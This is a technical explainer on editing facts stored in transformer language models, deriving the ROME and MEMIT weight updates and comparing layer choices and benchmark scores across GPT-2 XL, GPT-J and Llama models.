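The best reply to Hase and colleagues is that Meng and colleagues used average tracing results to choose a region of layers for each model, rather than a layer for each fact. For whole models, tracing and editing results agree to some extent. In the ROME paper's tests across layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at the layer chosen for ROME. In GPT-J, MEMIT did considerably worse when editing late layers, where tracing effects are low, than when editing early and middle ones. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped show that the last subject token is important.

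The ROME paper also reports that edits to attention fail to generalise. After one such edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model repeated the new location when given the original prompt but still called the tower a symbol of France. This is weaker evidence about where to edit, because the researchers changed attention by fine-tuning and the MLP layer with ROME, so both the method and the place differed.

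Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended the comparison to models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and MEMIT worked best in a range of layers that overlapped with the traced range but did not match it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to tracing. It reports that edits worked better at layers and words with higher indirect effects.

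Choosing a separate layer for each fact may improve edits only slightly. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a corrected version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer. They then compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that did best overall. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7% accuracy on the edited prompts, against 100% with a separate choice for each fact. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, the gap was wider, with 82.6% against 89.0%.

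Tracing didn't reliably find that single layer. Edits at the layer it selected scored 94.2% on CounterFact but only 68.9% on WikiBio. Datta and colleagues reached 95.9% and 74.8% by using gradients to choose the layer. For each layer, they multiplied the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one, then chose the layer with the largest total over a sample of facts. Tracing still beat picking a layer at random, so it is a rough guide to which region to edit, but trying the edits themselves is a better guide.

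### Sweeps and inherited defaults

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes finding the layer to edit either by causal tracing or by a sweep that tries the edits at every layer. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports such a sweep on Llama-3-8B, with 1,000 separate edits at each of its 32 layers. Layer 1 performed best for both ROME and MEMIT, and it also performed best in a sweep with MEMIT on Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had recommended layer 5 for Llama-2.

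Many studies do neither and take their layers from previous papers. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues took all of theirs that way. The usual choices are:

| Model | One layer | Several layers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17 | 13–17 | Tracing |
| GPT-J | 5 | 3–8 | Tracing |
| GPT-NeoX | – | 6–10 | MEMIT paper |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 4–8 | Earlier editing studies |
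| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 4–8 | Sweep for the single layer |

*Moir* (2026), a recent editing method, still uses tracing to choose a run of neighbouring layers for each of six models. It also gives a reason to be careful with inherited default layers, since training one Qwen3 model to follow instructions moved the peak effect by six layers. Park and Jo select their layers by direct measurement.

### What the choice of layer means for damage to text

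The dispute is about whether an edit succeeds, which is largely separate from whether it damages the model's text. An edit disturbs the values of overlapping keys whether or not the layer held the old fact, so an editor could locate a fact perfectly and still damage the model's writing. The failure of step 4 also doesn't explain why edited models repeat themselves, since ROME writes its facts successfully at layers where tracing finds little.

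The best layer for writing a fact may not be the best for the surrounding text. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J write short passages beginning with the subject and "is a" before each edit, then measured how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on them. Later layers generally did better on this measure, mostly reversing the ranking from the other scores. This may be because the effects of an earlier edit pass through more layers before reaching the output, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. Including the perplexity measure in the average reduced the differences between layers and moved the best ones towards the middle of the model.

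A sweep scored only on efficacy, generalisation and specificity could therefore select too early a layer. Yoon and colleagues used only those three scores to choose layer 1. Their fluency score for single edits at that layer is reassuring, at about 615, compared with 617 for a batch edited so cautiously that most of the edits failed. But fluency mainly measures repetition, and the score can stay high when the model describes the subject wrongly.

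Datta and colleagues also report fluency, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, fluency was 0.893 at the layer chosen by tracing and 0.891 at the layer chosen by their own method, where edits were more accurate. At the layer chosen by an older gradient method, fluency was only 0.819 and accuracy on the edited facts was only 40.6%. A poor choice of layer can harm both the edit and the text, but switching from the traced layer to the one with more accurate edits did not make the text more fluent.

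## ROME: writing one fact with a rank-one change

After choosing layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues take three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. They compute a key $k_*$ that represents the Space Needle, find a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris", and then change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. Only the third step changes the weights, and it needs no training because a formula gives the new matrix directly.

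### Computing the key

To get a key, run the model on a text that ends in "Space Needle" and read off the vector that enters $W$ at "Needle". This vector varies somewhat with the words that come before the name, because attention has already mixed them into the hidden state. "Today is a sunny day. The Space Needle" gives a slightly different key from "The Space Needle" at the start of a text. ROME therefore averages over several openings:

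$$k_* = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, each $x_j$ is a short random text that the model itself generates, and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the last token. The body of the ROME paper reports fifty of these random texts, each two to ten tokens long, while its appendix reports twenty, half of them five tokens long and half ten.

The exact number of openings makes little difference. ROME's overall score on CounterFact was 89.2 with the twenty openings, 89.3 with ten further openings of fifty tokens each, and 89.2 with a set of sixty short ones. With no openings, the score fell to 86.1.

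Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, show where the loss occurs. They made 5,000 single edits with the averaged key and 5,000 with the key from the bare prompt. On GPT-2 XL, generalisation was 95.8% with the averaged key and 88.7% with the bare one, while efficacy was slightly higher with the bare key. On GPT-J the gap in generalisation was only two points. (The code that Meng and colleagues released mixes the two keys in one formula, a slip that can make a single edit ruin the model.)

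### Finding the value

There is no table in which to look up the value for "is in Paris", so ROME searches for one. It runs the model on the prompt for the edit, overwrites the output of the MLP layer at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, and improves $z$ by gradient descent while all the weights stay fixed. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

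where $P_z$ stands for the model's probabilities with $z$ in place and $P$ for the original ones. The first term is small when "Paris" is a likely continuation of $p$, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after every one of the random openings.

The second term preserves the model's representation of what the subject is. It uses a second prompt, $p'$, "Space Needle is a". The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. If the unedited model would continue with "tower" or "landmark", a $z$ that made it continue with "restaurant" would raise the loss. Meng and colleagues call such a change essence drift. They set the term's weight, $\lambda$, to 100.

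The search runs for at most twenty steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. Since the second term can't be negative, a loss of 0.05 means that "Paris" has a probability of about 95% or more. That is far higher than the average of 27% that the model gave the true facts in the causal-tracing experiment. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 points on rephrasings.

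The loss does not favor a $z$ that preserves the tower's height or architect. Its second term covers only what comes after "is a", and it doesn't always work even there. For example, after a CounterFact edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had long used it as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, which is four times as large, still described it as a game after the same edit.

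### Deriving the change to the matrix

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly. Subject to that, its error on the old keys $K$ and values $V$ should be as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{W}K - V\right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Bau and colleagues posed this problem for image generators, where nonlinear steps followed the matrix, so they had to search for the answer numerically. In a transformer's MLP layer, the output of $W$ is already the value, so the problem has an exact solution.

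The method of Lagrange multipliers turns it into a problem without a constraint. It subtracts the constraint, multiplied by an unknown, from the quantity to be minimised. The constraint here is an equation between vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the unknown, $\Lambda$, is also a vector of 1,600 numbers:

$$L(\hat{W}, \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{W}K - V\right\|^2 - \Lambda^T\left(\hat{W}k_* - v_*\right)$$

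Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

By Premise 1, the original matrix satisfies the normal equation, $WKK^T = VK^T$. Subtracting this removes the unknown values $V$, and with $C = KK^T$ what remains is

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda \left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^T$$

The second equation follows from the first on multiplying by $C^{-1}$ from the right, since $C$ is symmetric. To find $\Lambda$, put this $\hat{W}$ into the constraint:

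$$Wk_* + \Lambda\left(k_*^T C^{-1} k_*\right) = v_*, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The complete update is therefore

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The first factor in the numerator, $v_* - Wk_*$, is the residual, the difference between the value for Paris and what the layer returns now. The second, $C^{-1}k_*$, determines which inputs the edit affects. If it were just $k_*$, every key that overlaps with the Space Needle's would receive part of the change. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $k_*$ that point in directions common in ordinary text and enlarges the parts that point in rare ones. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $k_*$ receives the full residual. Because $C$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, multiplying it by a constant has no effect, so ROME can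 use an average over sampled keys where the derivation has a sum.

Multiplying the new matrix by any key $k$ shows what the edit does to the rest of the model's inputs:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k^T C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The number $\alpha(k)$ is the share of the edit that is applied to $k$. It equals 1 for $k_*$ and should be close to 0 for everything else. The change has rank one because it can move the layer's output only along the line of the residual, whatever the input. The change is a column of 1,600 numbers times a row of 6,400, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. One constraint produces one such product. An editor can store the whole edit as 8,000 numbers, even though adding it to $W$ alters almost all of the matrix's ten million entries.

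Bau and colleagues point out that the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ depends on the key and the covariance but not on the new value. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris therefore affects the same inputs, in the same proportions, as one that moves it to Rome. The two edits differ only in the vector they add to the layer's output.

The formula also gives the minimum damage. With $\Delta = \hat{W} - W$, the penalty on the old keys comes to

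$$\left\|\Delta K\right\|^2 = \frac{\left\|v_* - Wk_*\right\|^2}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

An edit changes the layer's outputs for other keys only slightly if the new value is close to the old one, or if the key points in an unusual direction, which makes the denominator large.

### The two landmarks again

Take the small store from the second section, in which the Space Needle has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Eiffel Tower $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding up the two outer products gives the covariance and its inverse:

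$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

To edit the Space Needle, set $k_* = (1, 0)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, the denominator is 1, and

$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - v_{\text{Needle}})\,(1,\ -0.75)$$

For the Space Needle's key, the last factor is 1, so the store now returns $v_*$. For the Eiffel Tower's key, it is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0$, so the edit leaves the Eiffel Tower's value unchanged even though the two keys overlap. Without $C^{-1}$, the row would have been $(1, 0)$, and 60% of the change would have reached the Eiffel Tower. The penalty formula gives $\|v_* - v_{\text{Needle}}\|^2$, which is only the squared error from the intended change to the Space Needle's value.

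This works for any set of linearly independent keys, but a real layer has too many keys for them all to be linearly independent, so the edit must also change the layer's output for some other keys.

Protecting the Eiffel Tower also makes the edit more sensitive to small variations in the Space Needle's own key. Suppose that one opening tilts that key slightly to $(0.98, 0.2)$ and another tilts it to $(0.98, -0.2)$. The first receives 83% of the edit and the second 113%, whereas both would have received 98% with the plain row $(1, 0)$. This is why Premise 3, that a subject's key hardly depends on context, matters so much.

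He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, suspect that such variation explains why edits at layer 20 of GPT-J carried over to rephrased questions less often than edits at layer 5. After an edit at layer 5, the model answered a rephrased question correctly in 92.5% of cases in one set of facts and 79.7% in another. After an edit at layer 20, the figures were 31.7% and 28.1%. In a separate test, edits at layer 20 still had an efficacy of 94% on the original wording, so the model had the new fact but usually failed to give it when the question was rephrased.

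### How single edits score

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning, with Dai and colleagues' method of editing individual neurons, and with two learned editors, Knowledge Editor (KE) and MEND. They used each learned editor in its standard form, trained on Wikipedia text, and in a version that they trained on CounterFact. These are the results for 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL, with the first four columns in per cent:

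| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| Individual neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 | 30.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
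| KE, CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 383.0 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| MEND, CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 570.0 | 33.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

Every other method fails on at least one of the first three columns. Training the learned editors on CounterFact raised their generalisation to ROME's level, but the edited models then preferred the new object for more than 90% of neighbours. The same kind of training looks like an advantage on zsRE, which doesn't test neighbours. Versions of KE and MEND trained on zsRE did better than ROME on rephrased questions, though ROME had the highest efficacy, at 99.8%.

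Changing Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine illustrates the scores. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and it gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit. After the KE edit, it wrote that Curie "wrote medicine medicine medicine medicine", and it also called Millikan a doctor.

ROME lowers the fluency score by less than one per cent, from 626.6 to 621.9. On GPT-J, where Meng and colleagues made 2,000 edits, ROME lowered the score from 621.8 to 620.1, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 387.8. A score that low means constant repetition. After fine-tuning on the claim that the musician Garth Knox is native to Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and went on in the same way. After the ROME edit, it wrote a fluent sentence that contradicts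 the edit, in which his parents come from Frankfurt but he was born and raised in Hanover.

Human readers noticed a loss of fluency that this score doesn't capture, and ROME's own samples contain small stutters, such as "pastoral pastoral novels". *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports a much larger effect on perplexity, which rose from an average of 17.80 to 44.51 after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. A few very bad edits can raise an average like this, so the typical edit may do less harm than the figure suggests.

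The specificity score is also open to doubt. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) found that CounterFact fails to detect how unspecific ROME's edits are. Capped fine-tuning made more specific edits, but they still carried over less well to rephrased prompts.

ROME's main scores have held up. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, by Gupta and colleagues, used corrected code on 1,000 facts and reported overall scores of 89.6 for GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for GPT-J and 91.7 for Llama-2-7B. The method also works without a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied it successfully to Mamba, a recurrent language model with no MLP layers.

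A successful edit can leave the old fact in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* describes a single learned mask that switches off part of the model without changing the edited weights. The mask restored the original answer after roughly 75% to 90% of ROME edits, depending on the relation. Apparently the rest of the model still contains enough about the Space Needle to produce "Seattle", but the new value overrides it.

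### One fact, in one direction

Meng and colleagues name three limits. The first is that ROME writes one fact at a time, because its derivation allows only one constraint. The algebra itself allows more, since Gupta and colleagues later solved the same problem with thousands of exact constraints at once.

The second limit is that an edit works in only one direction. *But is it really in Rome* (Thibodeau, 2022) tested this, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave directions to the tower that led past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". In one sample, it then added that the tower was in Rome.

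Under the formula, the edit takes effect only when a key close to $k_*$ enters $W$. That normally requires the subject's name in the text, so a description of the subject isn't enough. When Thibodeau changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model answered "English" when the prompt named her but still "French" when it described her as the lead actress of a film she starred in.

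Other editing methods have the same problem. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested edits in reverse and found serious deficiencies in most existing methods. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a better edit, which installs keys from both sides of the statement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, attribute the problem to the model instead. They found that edits carry over to the reverse fact in models whose training has given them a bilinear representation of relations, but not in models without it.

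Questions that combine two facts can also leave out the edited subject's name. He et al. changed the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain in GPT-J, then asked for direct answers to questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model must identify the building internally before the edited layer can contribute, and it often does so too late. With edits at layer 5, it answered only 3.9% of such questions correctly, compared with 28.3% when the edit changed the first fact in the chain, such as which building is the tallest.

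They then wrote the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20. Average accuracy on the two kinds of question rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but on a hundred CounterFact edits the fluency score fell from 620.9 to 289.8 and specificity from 76.3% to 17.0%. In this experiment, editing a single fact was enough to make the text repetitive. ROME had computed each of the six changes as if it were the only one, so a text that names the subject received the full edit several times. He and colleagues conclude that an overly strong signal from the edit suppresses other information in the hidden state.

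### Invented details

The third limit that Meng and colleagues name is that an edited model makes up plausible details. In Thibodeau's example, the edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue from English to French, and the model then wrote that he was born in Paris, grew up there and had a French wife. The search for $v_*$ checks little beyond whether "French" is likely after one prompt, and a vector that achieves this may well make a French birthplace likely too. But not all of the invention comes from the edit, since the unedited model had written that Bezos was born in Seattle, when he was born in Albuquerque.

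## MEMIT: writing thousands of facts across several layers

Writing 10,000 facts with ROME takes 10,000 runs, and each run changes the matrix that the next one starts from. MEMIT calculates its changes from all 10,000 facts together and spreads them over several layers. To make this possible, it replaces ROME's requirement that the matrix store the new key-value pair exactly with a calculation that minimizes the total error across old and new pairs.

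### Deriving the batch update

Take a single layer first. Put the keys of the $u$ new facts side by side as the columns of $K_1$, and the values they should return as the columns of $V_1$. As before, $K$ and $V$ contain the old pairs. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on both sets:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \left\|\hat{W}K - V\right\|^2 + \left\|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\right\|^2$$

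This is Kohonen and Ruohonen's least-squares problem with a longer list of pairs, so its solution satisfies a longer normal equation:

$$\hat{W}\left(KK^T + K_1K_1^T\right) = VK^T + V_1K_1^T$$

By Premise 1, the original matrix satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. Write $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$ and subtract, and the unknown old values disappear:

$$\Delta\left(KK^T + K_1K_1^T\right) = \left(V_1 - WK_1\right)K_1^T$$

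With $C_0$ for $KK^T$ and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the residuals, one column per fact, the update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

The product $RK_1^T$ is the sum of outer products from 1972, with each fact's residual multiplied by its key. In the inverse, $C_0$ corrects for overlap with the old keys, as in ROME, and $K_1K_1^T$ corrects for overlap among the new ones. ROME has no equivalent of $K_1K_1^T$ because it inserts one fact at a time.

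### How much the old contents count

MEMIT's estimate of $C_0$ is the average over sampled keys multiplied by a constant, $\lambda$:

$$C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[kk^T\right]$$

The constant $\lambda$, which would cancel in ROME's formula, determines how MEMIT balances the layer's old contents against the new facts. Since $KK^T$ is a sum over old keys, $\lambda$ is in effect the number of keys the layer is assumed to hold. For GPT-J it is set to 15,000, which gives the old contents the weight of 15,000 sampled keys, while the experiments add at most 10,000 new ones.

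The effect is easiest to see with one fact. The formula then gives

$$\Delta k_1 = \frac{s}{1+s}\left(v_1 - Wk_1\right), \qquad s = k_1^T C_0^{-1} k_1$$

which is ROME's change multiplied by $s/(1+s)$. In the store with two landmarks, $s = 1$ for the Space Needle, so MEMIT would move its value only halfway to the new one. The old pair for the Space Needle is still in the sum and counts as much as the new pair. If the old pairs counted a tenth as much, $s$ would be 10 and the value would move 91% of the way.

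The average of $k^T\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]^{-1}k$ over the sampled keys equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. A subject with an average key therefore has $s = 16{,}384/15{,}000 \approx 1.09$, and editing one layer produces about 52% of the change intended for that layer. The percentage is higher for subjects whose keys point in rarer directions.

Meng and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found the trade-off expected from the formula. Raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation. The overall score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

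### Exact and soft constraints

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, by Gupta and colleagues, describes ROME and MEMIT as having the same two aims. Preservation means keeping the layer's outputs for old keys unchanged, and memorisation means making new keys return their new values. ROME treats memorisation as an exact constraint, while MEMIT treats it as a soft one by minimising the sum of the preservation and memorisation errors.

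For single facts, the difference is small. When Gupta and colleagues edited one layer with each method, MEMIT's overall scores on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were within 0.1 points of ROME's. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's soft constraint lowered generalisation from 96.7% to 91.7%, while fluency was slightly higher. Meng and colleagues also found that ROME generalised better than MEMIT when there were few edits, though its specificity was slightly lower.

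Exact constraints can cover a whole batch too. If each fact gets its own Lagrange multiplier, the derivation of ROME goes through almost unchanged and gives

$$\Delta = R\left(K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1\right)^{-1} K_1^T C_0^{-1}$$

Gupta and colleagues call this method EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer). When it edits only one fact, it is the same as ROME. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for each fact, and it has an inverse only if the new keys are linearly independent. If some keys are nearly dependent, the inverse contains very large numbers. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) similarly explains that MEMIT uses a soft constraint because thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or severely damage the model.

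Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix to keep the inverse stable. EMMET could then handle batches of up to 10,000 facts, with nearly the same scores as MEMIT. After batches of 256 edits to Llama-2-7B, both methods had reduced performance on four language tasks by similar amounts, although the researchers had hoped that exact constraints would do less harm to the rest of the model. Their explanation is that each key is an average over several openings, so matching the new value exactly at that average gains little.

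The algebra suggests a simpler explanation. Adding a number $\alpha$ to the diagonal turns EMMET's formula into

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\left(\alpha C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula with $\lambda$ multiplied by $\alpha$. The stabilised EMMET was therefore MEMIT with the old contents given a tenth of the weight, which fits the finding that EMMET needed a larger $\lambda$ to reach the same peak score. The comparison can't show whether exact batch edits would do more or less harm. Exact edits are generally impossible for 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, because 10,000 keys with 6,400 entries each cannot all be linearly independent.

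### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT can write only a limited number of facts into a single layer before the results get worse. Gupta and colleagues found that editing one layer worked well up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and 256 in Llama-2-7B. With larger batches, editing several layers gave better results in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not in Llama-2-7B. When Yoon and colleagues edited layer 1 of Llama-3-8B with batches of 16 to 4,096 facts, most scores fell as the batches grew, and specificity fell most.

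MEMIT uses several layers because every MLP layer adds to the same running sum, so each can supply part of a new fact. Meng and colleagues chose to divide the work evenly, citing earlier evidence that edits are more robust when the weights change less. With $L$ as the last of the chosen layers, the algorithm is as follows:

1. For each fact $i$, search for a vector $\delta_i$ that makes the new object likely when added to the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer $L$. The target is $z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i$.
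2. Go to the lowest chosen layer, $l$. Run the model to read the key of each subject there, and measure how far each hidden state at layer $L$ still is from its target.
3. Assign this layer an equal share of the remaining distance:

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

4. Put these residuals into the columns of $R$, calculate $\Delta$ from the batch formula and add it to $W^l$.
5. Move up to the next chosen layer and repeat from step 2, because the change has altered the keys and hidden states above it.

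The search in step 1 resembles ROME's, with the same random openings before the prompt. But it changes the whole hidden state rather than the MLP output, and the loss in the paper has no term against essence drift. Instead, the editor limits the length of $\delta_i$. In GPT-J, the limit is three quarters of the length of the original hidden state, and the search takes 25 steps.

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It assigns layer 3 a sixth of the distance, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 is assigned all that remains. Each layer would contribute a sixth of the total if it delivered its full share, but with a soft constraint the layers fall short. *DOW-KE* (2026) reports that each layer's shortfall passes to the layers above. The final shortfall shrinks as the number of edited layers grows, but never reaches zero. As a rough example, suppose every layer delivers half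 of what it is assigned and the layers in between pass the change on unaltered. Six layers then leave 23% of the distance uncovered, compared with 50% for one layer.

For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20,000 and limited the length of $\delta_i$ to three tenths of the hidden state's length. *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a variant of MEMIT, edits only layers 3 and 4 of the Llama models instead of the usual layers 4 to 8, and sets $\lambda$ to 1,000 for Llama-3-8B and 4,000 for Llama-2-7B. The best settings evidently differ a lot between models and variants.

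Spreading an edit across several layers makes the change at each layer smaller, but the edit still works the same way in later layers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* found that ROME amplified the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35-fold in GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT raised the contributions of layers 13 to 17 only modestly. After either method, attention in later layers boosted the new answer far more than the unedited model boosts a fact it knows.

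### Ten thousand facts in one update

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT with 10,000 CounterFact edits. The first four columns are in per cent:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
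| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 620.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 606.4 |

MEMIT made all 10,000 edits in one update, which changed each chosen matrix once. ROME had to make them one after another, and it scored at chance level, with a consistency score of 3.3 against 40.1 for MEMIT. The table therefore compares two ways of applying edits as well as two methods, and MEMIT's good fluency here doesn't carry over when it is applied repeatedly to the same model.

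Fluency barely fell on GPT-J but dropped by 14 points on GPT-NeoX. Specificity fell by about ten points on both models, so the edits also affected similar subjects. On zsRE, 10,000 edits raised GPT-J's accuracy on the edited questions from 26.4% to 96.7% and left its accuracy on unrelated questions almost unchanged.

Some relations are harder to edit than others. MEMIT and the other methods all had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays. Mixing two relations in one batch made little difference, since the scores were close to the average of the scores for the two relations edited separately.

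MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits to GPT-J on one graphics card. ROME took 12.3 hours, fine-tuning took 29 minutes, and MEND took 98 seconds, not counting its training. MEMIT spent about 6.5 hours finding the targets $z_i$ and most of the remaining 0.9 hours inverting the large matrix in the batch formula. The searches for targets are independent, so an editor could run many at once, which is impossible with ROME.

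Stricter tests give a less flattering picture. Dai and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top prediction, with a few unrelated words before the prompt. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, efficacy ranged widely:

| Model | Efficacy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 62.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 |
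| Llama-3-8B | 93.8 |

The unrelated words placed before the prompt account for much of the failure on Llama-2-7B. With 1,000 edits, efficacy was 86.8% on bare prompts but about 50% with those words added. This is evidence against Premise 3, that a subject's key hardly depends on the words before it.

Dai and colleagues also measured general ability after a single batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits, using six language tasks scored from 0 to 1. MEMIT shifted the average score by 0.04 on Llama-2-7B, 0.16 on Llama-3-8B and 0.27 on Qwen2.5-7B. One large batch can therefore harm a model considerably, even if the model learns the new facts well.

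### Objections to the equal split

The equal split has little theory behind it. The least-squares derivation does not imply that a vector that works at layer 8 is also the right one to add at layer 3, where five more layers will process it before it reaches its target. Later methods such as *MetaKE* (2026) still use the same rule.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested the split on 200 facts in Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Without changing the weights, they added each layer's share of the change to that layer's MLP output, one layer at a time. This raised the new object's probability by nearly 1 at the last chosen layer, but by less than 0.7 at every other layer and less than 0.1 at the first. When they instead searched for a separate vector at each layer, the increase was close to 1 at all of them.

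This test is strict for MEMIT, because the lowest layer is supposed to supply only a fifth or a sixth of the change and can't be expected to produce the new answer alone. A bigger problem is that the further a layer was below the last one, the less its assigned value resembled the value found by a separate search. Splitting the change this way may therefore get the direction of each layer's change wrong as well as the size.

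Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in a layer's update, and this bound grows with $L - l$. Much of that growth comes from a loose final step in the proof, which replaces the factor $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, always below 1, with $L - l$.

Their alternative, BLUE (Boundary Layer Update), edits only the first and last chosen layers and searches for a separate target at each. They compared it with MEMIT on single batches of 10,000 CounterFact edits. The overall scores here are harmonic means calculated from their figures:

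| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 626.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 90.0 | 626.1 |
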